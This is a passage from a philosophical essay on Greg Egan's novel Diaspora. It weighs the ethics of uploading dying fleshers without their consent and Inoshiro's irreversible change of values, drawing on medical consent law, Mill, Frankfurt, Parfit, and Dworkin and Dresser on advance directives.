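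The fleshers' mistake was more reasonable than Northern's, because they doubted a forecast about a distant star while she denied what was happening to her own body. Disbelief of that kind doesn't make someone incompetent, so the citizens had to accept a refusal while the danger was still a prediction. Once the sky had changed, the fleshers no longer held the belief behind their refusal. An English court reasoned similarly in *Re T* (1992). A young woman had refused a blood transfusion under pressure from her mother, after staff reassured her that there were alternatives. When she was unconscious and her life was in danger, the judges let doctors give her blood, partly because she had never considered that situation when she refused.

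If an injured flesher could still speak, the rescuers should have asked again instead of relying on what the flesher had said before the burst. The hard cases are people who could no longer speak.

### Treating someone who can't answer

Doctors stop an unconscious patient's haemorrhage without waiting for permission. They are guessing that the patient would probably want this, and the guess has good evidence behind it, since nearly everyone wants to live. This is usually called presumed or implied consent, although the patient hasn't consented to anything.

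In Atlanta, the evidence about what the fleshers would want is mixed. Citizens had been uploading people for nine centuries, and the fleshers or their ancestors had stayed behind, so a rescuer could hardly assume that they would welcome it. But choosing a biological life when healthy isn't the same as choosing death over a software life. Few people want a healthy leg amputated, but most would accept an amputation to save their lives.

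Someone who had clearly refused uploading would be in a different position. After a car accident in Ontario in 1979, Dr. David Shulman gave a blood transfusion to Georgette Malette, who was unconscious and carried a signed card saying that she was a Jehovah's Witness and would not accept blood under any circumstances. He may well have saved her life. The court awarded her $20,000 in damages, and an appeal court upheld the award in 1990. By this standard, the rescuers should have left alone any flesher who had said, "Even if the burst is real, don't upload me," but a flesher who had said only "I don't believe you" hadn't refused in the same way.

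Parents' refusals on behalf of their children deserve less weight. In many countries, courts let adult Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood for themselves but order transfusions for their children, who may not share the belief when they grow up. The child on Yatima's lap would have had an even stronger claim to be saved, because uploading would have left the child free to end vis life later if ve hated living as software. Death in Atlanta ruled out any later choice.

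This difference also favours uploading unconscious adults whose wishes are unknown. The rescuers could run the new citizen, explain what had happened and let ver stop if ve wished. A mistake would still be serious for someone who thought life as software was degrading, since ve would have to live that life for a while to refuse it. But a rescuer who wrongly let someone die could not correct the mistake.

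### A choice between uploading and death

Even a survivor who agrees to be uploaded has little choice, because the alternative is to starve or suffocate. People usually distrust an agreement made under such pressure, as when someone hands over money to a robber who threatens to kill them.

A robber pressures a victim by threatening to make things worse. In "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished such threats from offers, which improve on what would otherwise happen. A surgeon who says that a patient will die without an operation hasn't threatened anyone, and the patient's consent is valid even though only one option is tolerable. The citizens didn't cause the burst, so their proposal to survivors is an offer. If the diplomat had been right that the citizens had faked the danger, anyone who agreed would have been defrauded.

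An offer can still exploit someone who has no alternative. A rescuer who demands a drowning man's house as payment is offering him something better than death, but few people would think the man ought to keep a promise to hand it over. The polises would exploit survivors in a similar way if they saved only those who agreed to adopt a particular charter or outlook.

The rescuers could make the choice freer by offering more options. A mind that can run in a polis can also run in a gleisner body, which would let survivors keep a human shape, live at their usual pace and touch solid things. This might suit many fleshers better than life in a scape, although Orlando, who was horrified at the thought of gleisners on Earth, might have found it hard to become one. The rescuers could also start survivors at flesher speed, so that friends still waiting for rescue wouldn't seem frozen to them.

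### Why fleshers get less protection

If Ellis is right, citizens who would never enter a mad neighbour's mind without permission did something more drastic to dying strangers by uploading them. Konishi's operating system makes it impossible to alter a citizen without consent, but a flesher's only protection from the Introdus machines is the restraint of whoever carries them.

Treating them differently can be defended on the grounds that Konishi's rule protects a mind from alteration, and a faithful upload leaves the mind's values and memories as they were. Orlando wakes up with the same opinions about citizens, and from then on the rule protects those opinions too. The rescuers change what he runs on and let him decide what to think about it. Many fleshers would reply that their bodies were part of who they were, and that only someone who had never had a body would describe it as something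 to run on.

Urgency also matters. A mad citizen may suffer for millennia but could still recover or find a way to ask for help, whereas a flesher dying in a storm has less than an hour to live. Doctors make a similar distinction when they treat an unconscious stranger at once but seek consent before an operation that can wait.

Neither point explains why Konishi refuses *every* exception for its own citizens. If guessing a dying flesher's wishes is right, it is hard to see why guessing the wishes of a citizen who can't ask for an end to vis pain is always wrong. Konishi's best answer is still that a way into citizens' minds would endanger them all. But the Introdus machines are already a way into every flesher's mind, as the diplomat understood. A consistent Coalition would therefore want strict controls on who could carry the machines, and would give fleshers a say in those controls before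 the next emergency.

### Is the plot loaded against the fleshers?

TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, says the early chapters treat the conflict between citizens and fleshers as "so one-sided" that Egan seems to be trying to be the Ayn Rand of the transhumanists. The burst supports this criticism, since the citizens warn of a disaster, the fleshers call them liars, and the disaster comes. Call to Reason goes further than the events require when it describes the statics as prey to all the "paranoias, phobias and irrationalities" of natural humans.

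A novelist can make either way of life look better by choosing the disaster. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), nearly everyone lives underground, cared for by a vast machine. They die when it breaks down, while exiles on the surface survive. Neither that breakdown nor the Lacerta burst shows which way of life is better. The burst shows only that software on hardened machines can survive radiation that kills animals, and a sensible flesher could have accepted that without wanting to become software.

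The gamma-ray burst is nobody's fault, so the citizens can arrive as rescuers without having caused any of the damage. In The New Atlantis, Jacobs criticises the hope that the technology that has endangered people's bodies will also save them, and compares this hope to Stockholm syndrome. The story would reflect much worse on the citizens if the polises had made the Earth uninhabitable.

A critic of Egan's later novel *Zendegi*, quoted in *Greg Egan disses stand-ins for Overcoming Bias, SIAI in new book*, thinks Egan has always had trouble with characters he disagrees with, who end up as "puppets or strawmen". The diplomat in Atlanta fits this description. The fleshers' case would have been far stronger if Egan had given it to someone who believed the warning, told the children to go and chose to stay. But the target in *Zendegi* is a man who begs to be uploaded, so if Egan is unfair to people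 he disagrees with, they aren't all on the fleshers' side.

The fleshers' distrust also has a history. In *Diaspora by Greg Egan* (2018), a discussion on the forum of the shared science-fiction setting Orion's Arm, one reader called the statics low-tech and even luddite. Another disagreed, pointing to the Introdus and describing the fleshers as still recovering from a past catastrophe. Citizens could see the Introdus as a migration, but to those who stayed behind, it must have looked as though most of the human race had let machines dissolve them. A community with that memory has reason to be wary when two citizens propose that everyone else follow.

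The episode also reflects badly on the citizens. Their physics predicted the burst seven million years too late, and a gleisner with a robot body noticed the error while watching the sky from the Moon. Konishi had ignored the fleshers and the physical world for so long that it had to send two young citizens in old robots to warn the fleshers, and the pair saved only a few people. The failure makes Yatima determined to understand the universe and leads Inoshiro to stop caring about it.

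## Inoshiro's irreversible change of values

After the deaths on Earth, Inoshiro installs an old outlook in which striving is futile, a decision ve makes alone. In a 2007 essay for a master's course, *Artificial Self-Creation in the Science Fiction of Greg Egan*, Ellis quotes the novel's description of the outlook as "universally self-affirming". Egan explains, "Once you ran it, you could not change your mind," and adds that nobody could talk a user out of it. This outlook is designed to remove a citizen's wish to switch it off, whereas other outlooks might weaken that wish only as a side effect.

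Yatima discovers the change too late to discuss it. Ve tries to persuade Inoshiro to move with ver to Carter-Zimmerman, but Inoshiro no longer cares about the physical world, and disappears rather than go on talking. Yatima thinks, "What you are now is not Inoshiro," and nobody can undo the change. Yet according to the novel, the choice was Inoshiro's, and nobody else was entitled to question it.

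Questioning a choice is different from reversing it. In *On Liberty*, Mill thought that people could reason with a man who was harming only himself, or beg him to stop, but not force him. By that standard Yatima may question the decision, and has just been doing so. The narration stays close to Yatima's thoughts, so the sentence may express vis effort to accept the loss rather than Egan's opinion.

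### What Inoshiro's approval is worth

If Yatima asked whether the outlook had been a good idea, Inoshiro would presumably say yes. Inoshiro no longer holds vis old values, so ve can judge the change only by vis new ones, which include the conviction that they are right. Ve would therefore approve just as firmly whether the change had rescued ver from pointless misery or destroyed everything good in vis life.

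A hypothetical example shows how this differs from an ordinary change. Suppose a citizen moves to another polis, and vis friends think there is a 50 per cent chance that the move was good for ver. Of the people who benefit from such a move, 90 per cent say they are glad they went, and so do 40 per cent of those who don't benefit. If the citizen says ve is glad, vis friends should raise their estimate to 69 per cent (90 divided by 130). With Inoshiro's outlook, everyone is glad whether they benefited or not, so both figures are 100 per cent and the estimate stays at 50 per cent.

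A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct whenever the room is at 20 degrees, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Similarly, the outlook Inoshiro approves of may be right that striving is futile, but Yatima would need some reason other than Inoshiro's approval to believe it.

Yatima's dismay isn't conclusive either, because ve judges the outlook by values much closer to V. But Inoshiro, judging by V, could have approved of the change or rejected it. Before the disaster, ve could be bored with vis own habits, regret something ve had done or want to become a different sort of person. Because ve could have rejected the change, vis approval would carry some weight, whereas ve could only approve of V′ when judging by V′ itself.

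Egan's earlier novel *Quarantine* (1992) had already shown that a person's later approval of a change to their mind proves little. Sylvie Allouche, in *Glimpses of Humanity in Greg Egan's Science Fiction*, discusses its narrator, Nick Stavrianos, whose brain is rewired against his will by a device that makes him loyal to an organisation called the Ensemble. Nick knows exactly what has happened to him. He calls such devices obscene, but says of his own that he "wouldn't have wanted it any other way", and he is pleased to have a clear purpose at last.

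Inoshiro agreed to be changed and Nick did not, but both approve of the change afterwards, so their approval doesn't show whether they consented. If later approval could replace consent, the Ensemble could make any kidnapping acceptable by rewiring the victim to approve of it.

Nick keeps more freedom than his captors intended. Dr Lui, who has the same implant, persuades him that being loyal to the Ensemble needn't mean obeying the people who run it. Its leaders serve it for private reasons, while those with implants serve it unconditionally, so Lui concludes that the latter should decide what it really wants. The implant fixed the object of Nick's loyalty but left him to work out what loyalty required. Inoshiro's outlook removes this freedom too, since a person who thinks all striving is futile has little reason to look for a new interpretation.

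### Agreeing beforehand and being able to reconsider

Inoshiro's approval *before* the change is better evidence, because ve still held V and could have refused. But it was only a forecast, made soon after the disaster, while ve was still suffering from it. Ve also could not try the outlook first, the way Yatima tried Hashim's, because a trial would have been permanent.

A citizen who can reconsider an outlook doesn't have to predict its effects correctly beforehand. If ve chooses one that makes vis life worse, but has a 10 per cent chance each year of noticing and switching it off, the chance that ve will have done so within twenty years is 88 per cent. Those twenty years would take about nine days outside the polis. Inoshiro's outlook prevents ver from reconsidering, so the chance that ve will switch it off is zero, however long ve lives.

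The ability to reconsider doesn't prove that a change was good, since people can stay in a bad situation out of habit or fear. But when leaving is a real possibility for a citizen, each day ve stays adds a little evidence that the change was good. Inoshiro's outlook is irreversible, so the time ve spends under it provides no such evidence, however long it lasts.

Reboil summarises the episode as Inoshiro adopting Buddhism and permanently losing the will to strive. This is unfair to Buddhism, whose eightfold path includes right effort. In the traditional account of his death, the Buddha used his last words to tell his followers to keep striving. A Theravada monk may give up his robes whenever he likes, and in Thailand many men ordain for only a few weeks or months. Monks can spend a lifetime trying to want less while remaining able to stop. Inoshiro could have looked for peace in much the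 same way, with an outlook that lapsed every year so that ve could decide whether to continue.

### Grief and consent

The deaths badly shook Inoshiro, which raises doubts about whether ve could consent. Great distress can make it hard to think, but it doesn't usually prevent people from making decisions. In the MacArthur Treatment Competence Study (1995), Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum tested how well patients hospitalized with depression could understand, appreciate and reason about treatment. About three-quarters did adequately on every test. Inoshiro could probably have explained what the outlook would do and why ve wanted it, which is roughly what a doctor would check.

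The experience may also have led ver to conclude that effort often achieves nothing. Before the disaster, ve could joke about fleshers dying in pain. Afterwards ve knew some of them by name and had failed to save most of them. If ve did reach that conclusion, ve had better evidence than most citizens, and it would be wrong to dismiss it as a symptom merely because ve was upset at the time.

Grief changes with time, but Inoshiro's choice couldn't change with it. The psychologist Richard Seiden studied a similar mismatch in "Where Are They Now?" (1978), which followed up 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge between 1937 and 1971. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Many of them were probably quite sure they wanted to die when they went to the bridge, and they could never have discovered that the wish would pass if nobody had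 stopped them.

Some countries therefore make people wait before an irreversible decision. In Canada, doctors assessing a request for assisted death must usually take at least 90 days if the patient isn't already close to dying. A similar delay would hardly burden a polis, because 90 days of a citizen's experience at full speed last less than three hours on Earth. Inoshiro could have waited a subjective decade and still installed the outlook within the week.

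Waiting wouldn't have worked for everyone. Mark Carver, in "Axiomatic", had been grieving for five years when he bought the implant that let him kill his wife's murderer. A fixed delay stops people from deciding in the first shock, but it does little for those whose pain lasts for years.

### Carver's second decision

Carver's implant was supposed to suspend his belief in the value of human life for three days. When it wore off, he wanted to make the change permanent. Few readers would take his approval as a sign that the implant had improved him, even though it looks like much better evidence than Inoshiro's, because Carver's old beliefs had come back and he could have refused.

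He remembered how peaceful he had felt, and he wanted that peace again. But the implant had calmed him by convincing him that his wife, Amy, was "meat", so that losing her no longer mattered. That he wanted it again is good evidence that the implant stopped his pain, but not that he had been wrong to love her.

The implant did this because it altered both the belief and whatever in Carver's mind depended on it, since its makers had copied the brain structures of people who really held that belief. Carver knew beforehand that he couldn't fully predict the results. Strange Horizons calls his purchase the "Life is cheap" implant and quotes Egan's list of others, including one that hard-wires the premise "I am happy in my job." If an employer surveyed staff with that implant, they would report being happy whatever the job was like.

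Inoshiro may have made a similar bargain. Ve needed relief, and the outlook provided it along with a complete theory of the self. Ve had gentler options. An ordinary outlook could have dulled the pain for a while, or ve could have restarted from a copy stored before the disaster and lost only the memory. After restarting, ve could still have learned what happened and grieved later, which ve can no longer do, although many people would think it disrespectful to forget the dead.

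Allouche finds the same wish in Egan's story "Chaff", in which a biochemist has invented agents that can rewire any part of the brain. The narrator has killed people and can't stop thinking about them. He could use the agents to become someone who would never kill again, but he is tempted to remain a killer and remove only the torment.

Allouche suggests that a person remains human for as long as they still "have a problem", meaning that they can wonder about themselves and be torn between desires. By this test, Nick is still human because he worries about his own loyalty, and Carver stops being human while the implant is working. Allouche isn't fully satisfied with the test, and it seems too harsh. A contented grandmother with no serious doubts about her life is as human as anyone. The test should be whether a person could have doubts if something gave them reason to.

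### Frankfurt's willing addict

Ellis thinks Inoshiro freely chose a change that then took away vis freedom. Ve wanted to become someone who could cope with what ve had seen, so ve adopted the outlook. In Frankfurt's terms this wish was a second-order volition, a desire about which desires should guide one's actions, and Ellis takes it as a sign that Inoshiro was fully a person at the time. Ellis concludes that ve then became "something less than a full person", because ve could act only on volitions that came with the outlook.

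Inoshiro could have lost vis freedom even though ve now has exactly the desires ve wants to have. Frankfurt's 1971 paper describes a similar case, a *willing* addict who can't resist a drug but is delighted to be addicted, and who would try to revive the craving if it faded. Frankfurt thought that the addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he wants to be moved by the craving, but that his will isn't free, because the craving would move him even if he hated it.

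Inoshiro closely resembles the willing addict. Ve sincerely wants to stop striving, so when ve refuses to go to Carter-Zimmerman, the refusal is vis own. If ve somehow came to want something else, the outlook would stop that wish from having any effect. The addict might come to hate his addiction, as many addicts do, but Inoshiro can never turn against the outlook because it prevents ver from doing so.

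Frankfurt also thought that someone can be responsible for an act without having a free will, and Ellis uses this to argue that Inoshiro remains responsible for what ve has done to verself. The argument works for the decision to install the outlook, which ve made before it took effect, but is less convincing for what ve did later. If Inoshiro ignored a friend who needed help, it would be fairer to blame the earlier Inoshiro, who installed the outlook, than the later one, who can't switch it off, even if they are the same citizen.

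Ellis's phrase about being less than a full person is risky, because being a person protects a citizen of Konishi from interference. If friends could say that Inoshiro had stopped being a person, they could also claim that ve had lost that protection. Inoshiro still easily meets the polis's definition of self-awareness, so ve keeps all vis rights.

Ellis also draws on Friedrich Nietzsche, who wrote in *Thus Spoke Zarathustra* that humanity is a rope between animal and superman and that people should overcome what they are. Ellis takes this as a duty to keep transforming oneself. On this view, a permanent change of personality is acceptable as a step towards further change, but Inoshiro's change doesn't lead to any. Ellis thinks it was foolhardy but not wrong by Nietzsche's standard, though he adds that it resembles suicide and that Inoshiro's friends could see it as a failure of responsibility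 to verself. He thinks Nietzsche would have praised Carver, whose change left him free to change again.

Ellis's comparison ranks Carver, who shot someone, above Inoshiro, who harmed nobody else. Mill would have reversed the order, because he based the right to interfere with someone on the harm they did to others. Ellis holds Carver responsible for the killing. His comparison shows that the freedom to go on changing can't be the only thing that matters when someone changes their values, though it may still be what Inoshiro was most wrong to give up.

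### Free not to be free

Mill made one exception to his rule that adults may do what they like with their own lives when he argued, in *On Liberty*, that a contract by which someone sells himself into slavery should have no force. Society normally respects a person's choices because they are good evidence of what suits him and because his liberty matters. But Mill concluded that nobody can be "free not to be free", because a man who sells himself uses his liberty to give up all later use of it.

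Inoshiro can still move around the polis as ve likes, but ve gave up the ability to want to be anyone else. Even a man who signs himself into slavery keeps that ability, and he can hate his master, plan an escape or regret signing. The dream apes also lost the ability to change themselves, but their ancestors gave it up for them, while Inoshiro at least made the decision for verself.

Nobody is suffering and no later Inoshiro is begging for release, so this case is less urgent than that of a mad citizen in agony. Some people would say the lack of regret also makes Inoshiro's choice better than slavery. But by that reasoning, a slave owner could improve slavery by giving slaves a drug that made them love it, and most people would think the drug made it worse.

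Mill's solution doesn't transfer easily to a polis. He wanted courts to refuse to enforce the contract, so that a man who had sold himself could walk away. But the outlook itself keeps Inoshiro to vis decision, so a refusal to enforce it would change nothing. To give ver the same protection, Konishi would have to stop people from installing such outlooks or remove them afterwards, and either would mean controlling what citizens do to their own minds.

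### The promise to the young nobleman

Parfit described a case in *Reasons and Persons* that reverses Inoshiro's. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals expects to inherit a lot of land in several years. He intends to give it to the peasants, but fears he will lose his ideals by then. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He asks her to promise never to revoke it, even if he later begs her to, and says that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he changes his mind and asks her to revoke the document.

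Parfit thought she might reasonably feel bound by her promise. She made it to the young man, and the man now asking her to break it may seem to be someone else, who cannot release her from it.

Yatima feels much as the wife does about the person in front of ver. But the young nobleman had told his wife which set of values to obey, while Inoshiro never asked Yatima to protect vis old values from vis new ones. Instead, Inoshiro chose the new values and destroyed the old. To be loyal to the earlier Inoshiro, Yatima would have to respect the last important decision Inoshiro made.

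The nobleman also left the final decision to his wife, who could change her mind. If the peasants had already received land from the government, she could have decided that the promise no longer made sense. Inoshiro gave nobody that power, though ve could have asked Yatima to hold a key that would suspend the outlook if something important happened, such as the discovery of more survivors. Konishi's rule would probably have allowed this, since Inoshiro would have consented in advance.

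### Whose wishes count now

Doctors meet a version of this problem when a patient with dementia no longer wants what they once asked for. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She liked mysteries, though she seemed to open the book at a different place each day. Dworkin imagined that, while she was still well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed dementia. He thought doctors should obey it, even if she now seemed to enjoy her life.

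Dworkin distinguished two kinds of interest. *Experiential* interests are in having pleasant experiences, such as Margo's enjoyment of her books. *Critical* interests are in having a life that goes well by one's own considered standards. He thought only someone who still understood their life as a whole could decide what those standards required, so the earlier Margo had the authority to decide for the later one.

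The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagreed in "Dworkin on Dementia" (1995). She doubted that everyone cares as much as Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a consistent shape. People who sign such documents may also know very little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't correct a mistake later. Dresser thought doctors should pay more attention to the patient they have now, and that letting a contented woman die of a treatable illness was a poor way to respect a person.

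Although they disagree about Margo, Dworkin and Dresser would both probably leave Inoshiro alone. Dworkin would defer to the competent Inoshiro who chose the outlook. Dresser would judge by how the present Inoshiro is doing, and ve seems calm. Dworkin might conclude otherwise if grief had left Inoshiro unable to decide. The last competent Inoshiro would then be the one who set out for Atlanta. That Inoshiro was always looking for new experiences and would surely have hated the idea of ending them.

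Dresser's point about ignorance also applies to the choice itself. Inoshiro knew what the outlook taught but not what it would be like to believe it for tens of thousands of years. A patient who refuses treatment too hastily may lose the last years of their life, but Inoshiro could lose far more, and ve can't become curious about what ve is missing.

### Changing into someone else

If Yatima is right that Inoshiro no longer exists, the outlook has killed ver, and ve agreed to it. In *Permutation City*, Egan also explores where changing oneself ends and dying begins. *Attempting Immortality* (Farnell, 2000) opens with a passage from that novel in which a woman can't tell whether a man who may have rebuilt his own mind has made himself stronger or "died in silence".

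Farnell's clearest example is Peer, a software copy of David Hawthorne. Peer adjusts his simulated brain and gives himself one invented past after another, until almost nothing of Hawthorne is left. He comes to see himself as a series of people "linked together by the faintest thread of memory", and finally stops pretending that there is one real person behind them. Farnell thinks that this is no longer transformation but death, which defeats Hawthorne's purpose in having himself copied, which was to live forever.

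Peer may well have agreed to every step, but this doesn't mean Hawthorne agreed to the result. Small changes add up, so the first person in the series might be horrified by the last, even though nobody along the way accepted a change they disliked.

Inoshiro changed vis values in one step, so ve at least knew roughly what ve would become. Ve also presumably remembers Yatima, the fleshers and vis own past, which connects ver more strongly to vis earlier self than Peer is to Hawthorne. By Farnell's standard, Peer has probably died more completely. Yet a later Peer might take an interest in Hawthorne and rebuild some of what he lost, while Inoshiro will never want to be vis earlier self again, even though ve remembers exactly who that was.

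Yatima's thought is therefore probably too strong. People can lose a religion, abandon a career and stop caring about old friends without anyone thinking they have died. It would be more accurate to say that Inoshiro has survived but lost much of what Yatima loved in ver, and that Yatima is right to mourn the loss.

### Konishi's reply

Konishi's defenders can argue that Yatima has no right to interfere, whether or not Inoshiro survived the change. If ve did, the outlook is vis own choice about vis own mind. If ve didn't, a new citizen now exists who remembers being Inoshiro and wants to go on living, and removing the outlook would kill that citizen to bring back someone who had chosen to go.

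Citizens may also end their own lives, and Yatima doesn't try to stop Paolo from doing so. If Inoshiro was free to end vis life out of grief, it would be strange to forbid ver the outlook, which is less final. After running it, ve can still enjoy a scape or talk to a friend, though ve may see less point in either.

Anyone who wanted to cure Inoshiro would also need to show that vis new beliefs were an illness. People with power have often called a belief a disease because they disliked it. Soviet psychiatrists confined healthy dissidents to hospitals with a diagnosis of "sluggish schizophrenia", whose supposed symptoms included delusions about reforming society. The citizens of a polis full of ambitious mathematicians could easily see contentment with doing nothing as a symptom of illness.

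These are strong reasons not to rewrite Inoshiro now. They are weaker reasons to let people install such an outlook in the first place, because Konishi could object to the seal that prevents users from leaving without judging what the outlook teaches. It would then have to object just as much to a permanent outlook that made citizens love mathematics. But Konishi's founders refused to build permanent values into new minds, and Inoshiro has now given verself permanent values.

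The comparison with suicide is also a weaker defence of Konishi than it first appears. Suicide and the outlook both end a person's ability to reconsider, but only the outlook leaves someone who has to live without it, possibly for millions of subjective years, because of a decision made in a few terrible days.

Konishi could discourage such decisions without entering anyone's mind. Its library could attach an expiry date to every outlook it supplied, or provide sealed ones only after a delay. Determined citizens could get around this by removing the expiry date or getting a copy from another polis. But someone in Inoshiro's state might well take whatever was easiest to find, and an outlook that wore off after a year would have given ver the relief ve needed.

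### The copy

On the way to Atlanta, before the deaths, Yatima received a copy of Inoshiro's mind, presumably in case of an accident in the jungle, where ordinary backups couldn't reach them. Running the copy couldn't reverse Inoshiro's choice, because it would create a second Inoshiro without the outlook and leave the changed one as they were.

Inoshiro's permission probably didn't cover waking the copy if ve survived and chose to become someone else. Ve agreed that Yatima could bring ver back if the robot was destroyed, and had no reason to consider this other case. After the disaster, Inoshiro could have asked for the copy to be woken, but there is no sign that ve did.

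Still, the copy has V, which the changed Inoshiro lacks. Yatima could wake it, describe the outlook and ask whether it approved. Yatima would learn more from its answer than from anything the changed Inoshiro could say, because the copy could answer no. But the copy would never have seen the fleshers die. To judge the decision fairly, it would have to learn what happened in Atlanta, and it might then want the outlook too.

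Yatima also couldn't suspend the copy again after getting an answer, because once awake, ve would be a citizen with the same right as any other to decide what happened to vis mind.
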